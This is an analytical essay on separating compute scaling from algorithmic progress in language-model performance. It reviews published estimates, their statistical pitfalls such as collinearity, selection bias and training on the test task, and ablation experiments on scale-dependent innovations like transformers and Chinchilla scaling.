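| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 64% | 44–83% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 62% | 47–73% |
| Prices of open models | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 58% | 46–79% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1–50×) | 47% | 29–100% |
| MIRI, median slope | 16× | 37% | not given |
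| MIRI, overall judgment | 20× (2–200×) | 35% | 23–70% |

The intervals are not strictly comparable. The first two are 95% intervals, the one for prices is 90%, MIRI's is 80%, and the Rosetta Stone range is the spread across the three Llama families.

Compute's share reaches 100% only if r is 1, meaning methods did not improve. Only the Rosetta Stone range includes that value. These calculations have no equivalent of the MIT study's negative model effect. They describe the average trend, and two particular frontier models can depart far from it in either direction.

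The MIT study's estimate of shared progress in methods is in line with the others in the table. Mertens and colleagues put it at 7.5-fold between their first and last release periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little above the 2.7-fold of Ho and colleagues. If compute grew 5-fold a year, its share would be about 56%. The study reaches a far higher share because it estimates that frontier compute grew 5,000-fold in 19 months, or about 200-fold a year. It therefore differs from the earlier work mainly in its estimate of compute growth.

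Reports from 2026 have mostly reused these numbers. The 2-fold to 6-fold range for algorithms in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a 2024 study and matches the first interval of Ho and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* cites 6-fold a year for algorithms and 4-fold for compute, which makes compute's share 44%. A forum post from February, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three figures that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one is for the training compute needed to reach a given loss, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is the price-based estimate, which is for the cost of running a model rather than training one.

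### Why the rates differ

Part of the gap between 2.7-fold and 60-fold comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Ho and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and deliberately left out post-training, in which developers fine-tune a model after it has learned to predict text. Fine-tuning can raise benchmark scores a lot without making a model any better at predicting Wikipedia text. Estimates based on benchmarks include at least some of that gain, so they should be higher.

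Measuring at a fixed level of capability can also raise the estimated rate, especially when the level is high. Erdil and Besiroglu tested this on image classifiers. At 60% accuracy, the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months, or fell about 3-fold a year. At 88%, close to the best result of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000-fold a year. An old design may never reach the highest level however much compute it gets, so the estimated saving has no upper limit. This makes MIRI's 30,000-fold result less surprising.

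The choice between fixed capability and the frontier doesn't fully explain why the estimates differ, though. The Rosetta Stone paper also applies a version of the fixed-capability method to its own data and gets a median of about 10-fold a year (range 2-fold to 400-fold), compared with 6-fold from its main method. Changing the method shifted the estimate by less than a factor of two, which is small next to the uncertainty in either number.

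The decompositions also cover different periods. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, before reasoning models spread. On the Rosetta Stone scale, frontier capability rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Compute growth did not double too, so methods may well have contributed more in recent years than an average over 2012–2023 suggests.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against rapid algorithmic progress on some benchmarks. It used data on about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a boundary, the score that only the best models exceed at a given level of compute. The boundary was fitted to older models and checked against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected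 share. If methods had been cutting compute requirements 6-fold a year on those tests, many more of the newer models should have exceeded the boundary. In mathematical reasoning, however, the boundary kept rising.

The check counts how many models cross the boundary, not how far past it they go, so it doesn't give a yearly rate to compare with the others. But it does suggest that the gain from methods at fixed compute is close to zero on some benchmarks and large on others. An index that averages ten or 38 tests hides that difference, and its rate depends partly on how many of the tests involve mathematics.

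## Can observational data separate compute from better methods?

Nearly every estimate so far of compute's share of performance gains uses observational data, meaning records of models that developers built for their own reasons. Nobody assigned compute to those models at random, so the compute coefficient can include the effects of release dates, developers' skill and better training data.

### Compute and release dates rise together

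Suppose every developer uses ten times more compute each year, and log-odds rise by 1.0 a year. Two explanations fit every model perfectly. The compute coefficient could be 1.0, in which case methods have not improved and scaling alone accounts for the whole gain, or it could be 0.5, in which case scaling accounts for half and better methods add the other 0.5 each year.

Observational data can separate compute from better methods only if they include a model that departs from the compute trend. If a developer reused the original compute budget two years later, any gain over the old model would come from better methods, and no gain would mean that methods had not improved. For example, a gain of 1.0 in log-odds would mean that methods had added 0.5 a year.

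Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It makes the estimate of the compute coefficient imprecise, but doesn't by itself bias it up or down. It also links the errors in the two estimates, so that if the compute coefficient is too high, the estimate of progress from better methods is too low.

Measurement errors can bias the estimated split between compute and methods in either direction. Release dates are public, while compute figures are often guesses. When two inputs rise together and one is noisy, least squares tends to shift credit to the accurate one. Here the accurate input is the release date, which stands in for methods, so methods get credit that belongs to compute. Misleading dates, such as the MIT study's upload dates for fine-tuned versions of older models, can shift credit from methods to compute.

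The models in the MIT sample vary widely in compute because developers kept releasing small ones throughout the period. Separating compute from methods is harder at the frontier, because nobody trained a model using 2023 methods with close to GPT-4.5's compute. The estimate of how much newer methods help therefore comes mostly from smaller models, and the equation extrapolates it linearly to the largest ones.

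One way around collinearity is to take the slope from within model families, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of task that a model completes half the time. It starts from an identity:

growth in capability = slope × (growth in compute + growth in methods)

All the growth rates are in logarithms. A trend over time gives only the left side of the equation, and a trend in compute estimates gives one of the two terms in brackets. If the slope is known from another source, we can find the growth in methods by subtraction. Here the slope came from two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

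The estimated gain from methods is 3.5-fold a year (1.265 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it accounts for about 56% of the growth in effective compute, or between 31% and 71% across that interval. The paper urges caution about applying a slope estimated from two model families to other developers' models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on individual innovations and suggests that growing compute budgets may produce much of the progress that regressions attribute to the passing of time.

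### Developers choose their own budgets

Developers usually test their methods on small training runs before committing to a large one, and the results can affect how much they spend on it. If so, compute depends on the quality of the methods, and the regression has no variable for that quality.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the consequences for the language-model estimates of Ho and colleagues. Their equation assumes that methods improve smoothly with the calendar and that everyone has the same methods in a given year. Read literally, that would rule out one company having better algorithms than another, or than a university. Whitfill therefore adds a latent term, ε, which is the part of a developer's quality that the calendar doesn't explain and the data don't record:

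effective data = D × e^(h × years + ε)

D is the number of training tokens and h is the yearly rate of improvement. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill ignores the penalty for finite model size and the loss of a perfect predictor. The logarithm of the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β × h × years − β × ε

β is the exponent on data, as in the original equation. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without its last term. If developers with high ε also use more data (D), the loss falls for both reasons, but researchers will attribute the whole drop to D.

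The size of the error depends on the covariance between ln D and ε, which is positive when better developers use more data and negative when they use less. Let c be that covariance divided by the variance that remains in ln D after removing its trend over time, and let s be the yearly growth of ln D. Whitfill's results then simplify to

estimated β = β × (1 + c)

estimated h = (h − s × c) / (1 + c)

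Suppose methods really improve at 0.45 a year and datasets grow at 0.9 a year (about 2.5-fold). If c is 0.2, the estimated exponent is 20% too high and methods appear to improve at 0.23 a year; if c is −0.2, it is 20% too low and they appear to improve at 0.79.

The formula also shows why collinearity makes selection worse. If data or compute is closely correlated with time, little of its variance remains after removing the trend. This remaining variance is the denominator of c, so even a weak link between quality and budget can produce a large error.

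Whitfill gives reasons why the bias could go in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because the engineering skill behind one helps with the other. In that case the regression attributes gains from better methods to scaling. But a company with better algorithms may not need to scale as much. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic and xAI compete to release the best product, and if Anthropic's algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset, it has no reason to pay for a massive one. Efficient developers then train smaller models, so the estimated slope is too flat and some of the effect of scaling is attributed to methods.

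To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated a true improvement rate of 45% a year, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of correlations between developer quality and dataset size. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

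Whitfill also offers one piece of empirical evidence. Experiments that hold the training recipe fixed, such as those of Hoffmann and colleagues, give an exponent on data of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04 from observational data. If selection explains the gap, Ho and colleagues have overstated progress roughly ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two results could differ for many other reasons.

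Selection probably does not explain the whole drop in the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04. For it to do so, c would have to be about −0.89. The same formulas would then imply that methods got worse over time, unless datasets grew by less than about 11% a year, and they grew far faster than that. A likelier cause of much of the gap is that Ho and colleagues leave out the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Without that term, the fitted curve must keep falling toward zero, so it needs a smaller exponent to match losses that are leveling off. The ninefold gap is therefore weak evidence of selection, although the general argument about selection stands.

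The argument applies to the MIT regression too, with compute in place of data. Developer effects reduce the problem because they absorb any advantage that a company has in all its models. But each company has a single effect for the whole two and a half years, because Mertens and colleagues say they had too few models to let these effects change over time. A company's improvement therefore ends up in its model effects, or, if its budgets grew as it improved, the regression attributes part of the improvement to compute. The 687 models (of 809) from outside the ten major developers share just three group effects, so most differences in skill among their developers remain uncorrected.

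Small values of c would change the answer. With the study's own figure for GPT-4.5's compute, scaling alone more than accounts for the gain, but a c of 0.15 would erase that surplus, and any higher value would leave scaling short. With the hardware estimates, scaling alone falls short, but a c between −0.11 and −0.32 would make it sufficient. Nobody has measured c for these models, and it could plausibly be positive or negative.

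### Data quality, teacher models and fine-tuning

A model's compute figure leaves out the quality of its training text and the compute used for any larger "teacher" model whose output the developer used, a practice called distillation. Fine-tuning barely changes the figure because it adds very few operations.

Where the resulting gains end up in the regression depends on who gets them. Take a small model with 10^22 FLOP and log-odds of −2.0, and a large one with 10^24 FLOP and log-odds of −0.4, so that each tenfold increase in compute is worth 0.8. Now suppose that better text adds 0.8 to some models:

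- If every model released in the later period gets the better text, the gain goes into the period effect, and the slope stays at 0.8.
- If only one company has it and uses it for all its models, the gain goes into the developer effect, and again the slope is right.
- If only the large model gets it, the slope rises to 1.2, and compute gets credit for the text.
- If only the small model gets it, for example because a larger model taught it, the slope falls to 0.4.

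Developers often use distillation, in which a large model helps produce or improve a small one. The small models then perform well for their recorded compute, so a regression on such data understates the effect of compute. Curating training data more carefully for the most expensive runs tends to make the regression overstate it.

Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets, teacher models and fine-tuning strategies as part of a company's technology. That is reasonable for a study of secret sauce, but a teacher model's advantage may come from a huge training run, in which case some of what the study counts as technology is compute used to train another model. The equation used by Ho and colleagues can't distinguish better text from better use of text. They cite work in which developers could train on much smaller datasets by using textbook-quality examples or removing poor ones.

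Fine-tuned versions of the same model can score very differently even when their recorded compute is the same. Zhang and colleagues cite a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, that has "Benchmaxx" in its name and scores 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best version scores 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but note that isolated spikes like this can reflect overfitting to the benchmark or leaked test questions, since other developers usually reproduce a real improvement.

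### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can legitimately raise a model's benchmark score by training it on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. A developer might add question-and-answer text to the main training data, or choose the mix of data sources that produces the best benchmark scores. Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

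In a study first posted in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared base models trained before and after November 2023, using a regression that holds compute fixed. The study covers 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. In an ordinary decomposition, these gains would count as shared algorithmic progress.

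They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and retested them. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples, or 200 million tokens. Even three passes through the larger set come to about 0.03% of the text used to train Llama 2. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

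| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models' gain from practice alone | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

For the last row, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to copies of the larger old models and compared them with the originals. Practice alone produced a gap slightly bigger than the one between old and new models. This is expected if practice explains the gap between old and new models, because not every newer model had practice.

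Another check makes it unlikely that newer models lead on MMLU because they memorized test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when testers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. When testers instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they do on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

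This is some of the best evidence for scaling. Once all the models have had the same task-specific training, compute predicts MMLU scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.989), and release date adds almost no predictive power. On that measure, an older training method with a newer compute budget would have done about as well as the newer method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report the same pattern on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

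The adjusted scores measure something somewhat different, though. GPT-4.5's published score includes the benefit of whatever practice OpenAI gave it. Llama 2 70B, scaled up with nothing else changed, would have had only the practice that Meta gave it in 2023. So for published scores, practice is a method that contributed to the gain, even if it took few resources. The adjustment could also hide a real advance. If models learn to reason through arithmetic from newer training text, and older models learn the same skill from the practice material, the two groups will have equal adjusted scores even though the newer text improved the models trained on it.

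The result also covers only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. Even among these, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find that newer models modestly improve the best score available at a given compute level after the adjustment, so some progress in methods remains.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuned reasoning models. In a direct comparison, the fine-tuned versions beat their base models by 27% on average. Most of that advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning aligned each base model with the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on a stronger model's output, kept a consistent lead. Task familiarity may therefore account for much of the apparent gain from fine-tuning, but distillation seems to add more than familiarity.

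### Tracking the best score at each compute level

Zhang and colleagues look at the best models instead of the average one. At each compute level, they estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They model this boundary as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute and fit it with a penalty that weighs models above the curve far more heavily than models below it. Using the 98th percentile instead of the top score keeps a single outlier, such as the Benchmaxx model, from setting the boundary. It also avoids a bias from sample size, because the top score tends to rise when developers release more models, even if their methods don't improve.

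To test whether the boundary moved over time, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the three quarters through March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next, using only compute levels that both periods covered. This avoids the long extrapolation in the MIT counterfactual. The boundary held to within two percentage points on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. It moved on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

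A stable boundary on MMLU-Pro favors the MIT claim, but the check is weaker than it looks. The boundary is meant to sit above 98% of models, so an error of two points could mean that 4% of newer models exceed it, twice the expected share. A boundary that ignored compute missed its target by only 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 points for the S-curve. A quarter is also a short time in which to detect better methods. If methods improved 6-fold a year, they would improve about 1.6-fold in a quarter, worth about 0.15 in log-odds at the MIT slope. That would raise a score of 50% by about four points, which would be easy to miss.

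Many of the models in successive periods also come from the same base models. There are 167 versions of Llama-3-8B in the first period, 113 in the second, 156 in the third and 197 in the last. When a later version fails to beat the earlier ones, it shows that fine-tuning has stopped adding much. It doesn't show whether pretraining has improved, because all the versions share the same pretraining.

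Zhang and colleagues partly address this by testing another 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including newer families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The old boundary still held as an upper limit on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were on MATH Level 5. This is better evidence because it covers a longer period and new base models. However, the published breakdown covers 1,346 of these models, and about four-fifths of those come from bases released before 2025.

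A comparison with an older model suggests that the MMLU-Pro boundary rose earlier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can score up to 56%. Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first MIT period, used nearly that much compute but scored only about 37%. After a small correction for compute, the difference is about 0.8 in log-odds, similar to the MIT estimate of 0.7 for shared progress. If the boundary has been stable since mid-2024, most of that rise came before then. Training on test-like material, which became more common from late 2023, could explain the timing. It would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that, before fine-tuning, base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics.

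The stable boundary supports the claim that compute scaling alone accounts for gains on MMLU-Pro from about mid-2024 onward, but not over the whole period from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which began a year earlier.

Comparing models with the same parameter count can overstate the gains from better methods. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MMLU-Pro score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% over the period their data covers. But developers trained later models of that size on far more text, which took more compute, so the 37-point gain did not come at fixed compute.

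The evidence is thinner for closed frontier models. Using public compute estimates, Zhang and colleagues found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but they found no visible pattern on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. They also checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME scored higher on it than their results on an older mathematics benchmark would predict. Among 90 models, the later ones did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The check would miss the effect of general training on competition mathematics, which should raise both scores.

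### An experiment that could separate them

Whitfill proposes two remedies for selection. One is to find what economists call an instrument, which here means something that changed developers' compute without changing the quality of their methods. Good candidates are scarce. A delayed chip delivery would not qualify, because a company short of chips has a strong reason to work on efficiency, which would change its methods too. The other remedy is to assign compute or algorithms at random in an experiment.

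To test this at the frontier, a team could take the data, design and training procedure of a 2023 model and of a 2025 model, and train each recipe at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. It would repeat the smaller runs to measure random variation between runs, and test every model both as it stands and after the same practice on tasks like those in the test.

The rise in the old recipe's score from one compute level to the next shows the effect of scaling alone, because nothing else changes. The gap between the two recipes at a given compute level is the effect of better methods. If that gap, measured in log-odds, is the same at every level, a single period effect describes it well. Adding runs that combine the old training procedure with the new data would separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms. If the new data include text generated by a larger model, the team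 should also record the compute used to train that model.

With H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilization, one run at each of the four levels for both recipes would cost about $3 million in compute. Adding a level at 10^25 FLOP would cost another $28 million, and a level at 10^26 about $280 million. An experiment that stopped at 10^24 would reach just past Llama 2 70B, where the MIT comparison begins. Covering the remaining two to three orders of magnitude up to the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 would still require extrapolation, but developers' budget decisions would not have influenced the slope.

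## Do algorithmic gains themselves depend on scale?

A 2025 training recipe might outperform a 2023 recipe by the same amount at every compute budget, or its lead might grow with compute. The additive regressions behind many of the estimates so far assume that the lead stays the same. They calculate the compute factor as 10^(δ / β), where δ is the effect of the better method and β is the compute coefficient. This formula doesn't include the model's own compute, so it implies that if better methods are worth 7.5 times the compute to a small model, they are worth the same multiple to a model ten thousand times larger.

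A scale-dependent innovation breaks this assumption, because its advantage over older methods grows with training compute. On a plot of log-odds against compute, it produces a steeper line instead of shifting the old line to the left. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude by which a budget exceeds some starting budget. Then

old method: log-odds = a + β × x

new method: log-odds = a + δ + (β + γ) × x

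where γ is the extra slope. To match a new-method model at budget x, an old-method model needs M times the compute, with

M = 10^((δ + γ × x) / β)

If γ is zero, this is the usual formula. If γ is positive, M rises with every increase in the budget.

Suppose a developer starts at x = 0 with the old method and later trains at budget x with the new one. The total gain is β × x + δ + γ × x. More compute with the old method would have given only β × x, and the new method on the old budget would have given only δ. The γ × x term appears only when the developer changes both, so it can't be credited to either alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* similarly argues that practice problems for reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method that uses them, so it is hard to say whether the data or the method caused more of the progress.

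An additive regression has no term for γ × x, so least squares spreads its effect over the other terms. If γ is positive, the fitted β is an average of the old and new slopes. This is too steep for the old method, so the regression overestimates the score from scaling alone. The fitted δ is roughly the gap between the methods for a typical model in the sample, which is smaller than the gap at the frontier.

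### Removing innovations one at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments on this question for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They wanted to know which innovations produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Neil Thompson co-wrote both this paper and the MIT study of 809 models.

They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retuned the learning rate. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP.

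| Component | Newer version | Older version | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range | Before each block | After each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, which adjusts the parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 or 1.87, depending on the version of the paper |
| Position encoding, which marks word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
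| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate factors for four changes predicts a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that an old component does more harm among modern ones than it did in its original setting. Multiplying published gains together therefore overstates the total. Even with generous allowances for innovations they took from the literature, the team could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

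### From LSTMs to transformers

The team found a much larger gain by comparing whole designs at several scales. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones, and can process a whole passage at once during training.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled within the range the team tested directly.

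They then subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and fitted power laws to the remainder. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. For a 2017-style transformer with the four older components, it was 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope. Extrapolating the two transformer curves from 10^17 to 10^23 FLOP widens the gap between them only from about 1.2-fold to 2.2-fold. Changing the optimizer also left the slope almost unchanged.

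Processing a whole passage at once saves time on parallel chips, but it cannot by itself explain the transformer's steeper curve, because the comparison is based on the number of operations rather than running time.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. The rule from Kaplan and colleagues puts most additional compute into parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For this comparison, Gundlach and colleagues trained no models. They assumed that the Hoffmann loss formula is correct and calculated how a developer would fare by following the Kaplan rule, which for a budget of C FLOP is

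parameters = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73

tokens = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules nearly agree. The Kaplan rule gives about 270 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, and the Hoffmann formula gives about 230 million and 7 billion. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives 370 billion parameters and only 90 billion tokens, while the Hoffmann formula gives 20 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens.

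By the paper's formula, switching from the Kaplan rule gives no gain at 10^19 FLOP, but is equivalent to having about 3.4 times the compute at 10^22 FLOP and 9.4 times at 2 × 10^23. A developer with a small compute budget would have had no reason to switch. Part of the gain comes from correcting an error in the Kaplan rule, which later researchers traced to the small size of the test models and to how the team counted parameters and started its training runs. The gain therefore applies only to developers who would otherwise have kept following that rule as their budgets grew.

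### Extrapolating to large budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they treat as the compute frontier of 2025. At that scale, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold. Moving from LSTMs to Kaplan-style transformers contributes a factor of 846, and rebalancing contributes a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

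The original version of the paper estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2023, with 89% of it from two scale-dependent changes. The revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold, still mostly from the same two changes. Both totals are within about a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate. That is fairly close for such different methods, but the extrapolation is loose enough that some of the agreement could be luck.

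The largest LSTMs and transformers in the experiments used very roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2025 figure relies on extrapolating the curves across about six orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the 2023 total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP comes from a trend across notable models and is about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it is below the frontier in the usual sense.

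A more basic worry is that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. Researchers long believed that the SGD optimizer was far worse than Adam for transformers, until better settings removed most of the difference. Earlier results on slopes are mixed. The paper cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper curve for transformers on speech, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between transformers and LSTM-transformer hybrids.

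### The two counterfactuals with different slopes

The fitted curves from the paper show what different slopes do to a decomposition. For a budget of C FLOP they are

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

Take a small budget of 10^17 FLOP and a large one of 10^23. The curves give four losses (lower is better):

| | 10^17 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.78 | 3.04 |
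| Transformer | 4.16 | 2.53 |

An LSTM would need about 37 times the compute to match the transformer at the small budget, and about 7,900 times at the large budget. The latter comes to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5. The compute factor for the same innovation therefore depends on the size of the model.

Even at a single compute budget, the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM depends on which model has that budget. A transformer needs about 650 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP, but the factor is 7,900 when the transformer is the one trained with 10^23 FLOP and the LSTM has to match it. The two factors would be equal if the models' scaling lines were parallel.

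In the "old method, new compute" counterfactual, an LSTM gets a million times more compute, and its loss falls from 4.78 to 3.04. In the "new method, old compute" counterfactual, a transformer on the small budget has a loss of 4.16. The actual endpoint, a transformer on the large budget, has a loss of 2.53.

The contributions are easiest to compare using the logarithm of the amount by which loss exceeds 1.9, because both curves are straight lines on that scale. More compute alone produces 61% of the improvement, and the new design alone produces 16%. The remaining quarter or so is the interaction, which requires both. A researcher who changes compute first and credits the rest to the design will attribute 61% of the improvement to compute, while one who changes the design first will attribute 84% to compute. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is about 72%.

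### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separated innovations this way before Gundlach's team did. It compares a new algorithm with its predecessor at a baseline compute budget and at a larger one. It calls the advance compute-independent if the gain is similar at both budgets, and compute-dependent if the new algorithm helps little or even hurts at the baseline but helps a lot at the larger budget.

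They used published figures for training compute to estimate the gains. In translation from English to German, for example, the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A second comparison gave about 50, so they put the transformer's compute factor at 20 to 50. They also classified two later designs as compute-dependent: mixture-of-experts models, with a factor of about 7, and sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones, with a factor of 4.8 to 7.

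Sanderson and colleagues also tested two sizes of a small GPT-style model. Three compute-independent methods (layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline as size increased. That trend is in the expected direction, but these methods did not beat the baseline at either size tested. The 3.5-fold figure also needs care, because FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

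In the newsletter essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances. That share seems to compare the multiples themselves. In orders of magnitude, the unit most decompositions use, the share is about 85%, based on the team's own factors. Josephson also says the classification relied partly on a reading of the literature, because the team couldn't test every method at several scales.

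Mixture-of-experts is the hardest case to classify. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant gain of at most 2-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, argues that this is too low and cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. Their estimates differ, but the gain grows with compute in both studies. The essay also mentions data filtering, which has the opposite trend. One study found that removing poor text helps at small compute budgets and hurts at very large ones, so γ can be negative.

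### The interaction test in the MIT study

When Mertens and colleagues let the compute coefficient differ between release periods, it was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second (standard error 0.169) and 0.160 higher in the third (standard error 0.193). They report no evidence of a meaningful shift.

The test is too imprecise to reliably detect even a large change. The 95% interval for the third period runs from −0.22 to +0.54, so the slope could have fallen by as much as a third or risen by as much as 84%, though it is unlikely to have doubled. On the loss curves, the transformer's exponent is 39% larger than the LSTM's. If the MIT slope had risen by the same proportion, the test would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

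The point estimate would also matter if it were right. Over the 5,000-fold increase in compute that the study assumes between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, an extra slope of 0.160 adds 0.59 to the log-odds, almost as much as the 0.69 that the main regression attributes to all shared progress. The interval allows the interaction to contribute anywhere from −0.8 to +2.0, compared with a total rise of only 2.54.

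Another set of estimates in the MIT study hints that algorithmic gains depend on scale, because larger models gained more from newer methods. Among the major developers' 61 larger models, shared progress by the last period was 0.80 in log-odds, compared with 0.26 among their 61 smaller ones. For the middle period, the estimates are 0.75 and −0.24, a difference of nearly three standard errors if they are independent. But the two halves contain different mixes of developers, and each is small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

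However, there is good reason to expect the interaction in these data to be small. The sample begins in October 2022, after both of the big changes that Gundlach's team identified, the transformer (2017) and the Chinchilla result (early 2022). Llama 2 70B was already a transformer with about 29 training tokens per parameter, so it benefited from both. Mixture-of-experts is the most likely exception, but the study counts all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, which hides much of that design's advantage.

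### Which factor gets the credit?

These results can be read as showing that compute growth explains even algorithmic progress. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the MIT team, says that what looks like algorithmic progress may be driven by compute scaling rather than by many incremental innovations. Forethought estimates from the paper's curves that if compute budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. That would have removed about half of the algorithmic gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

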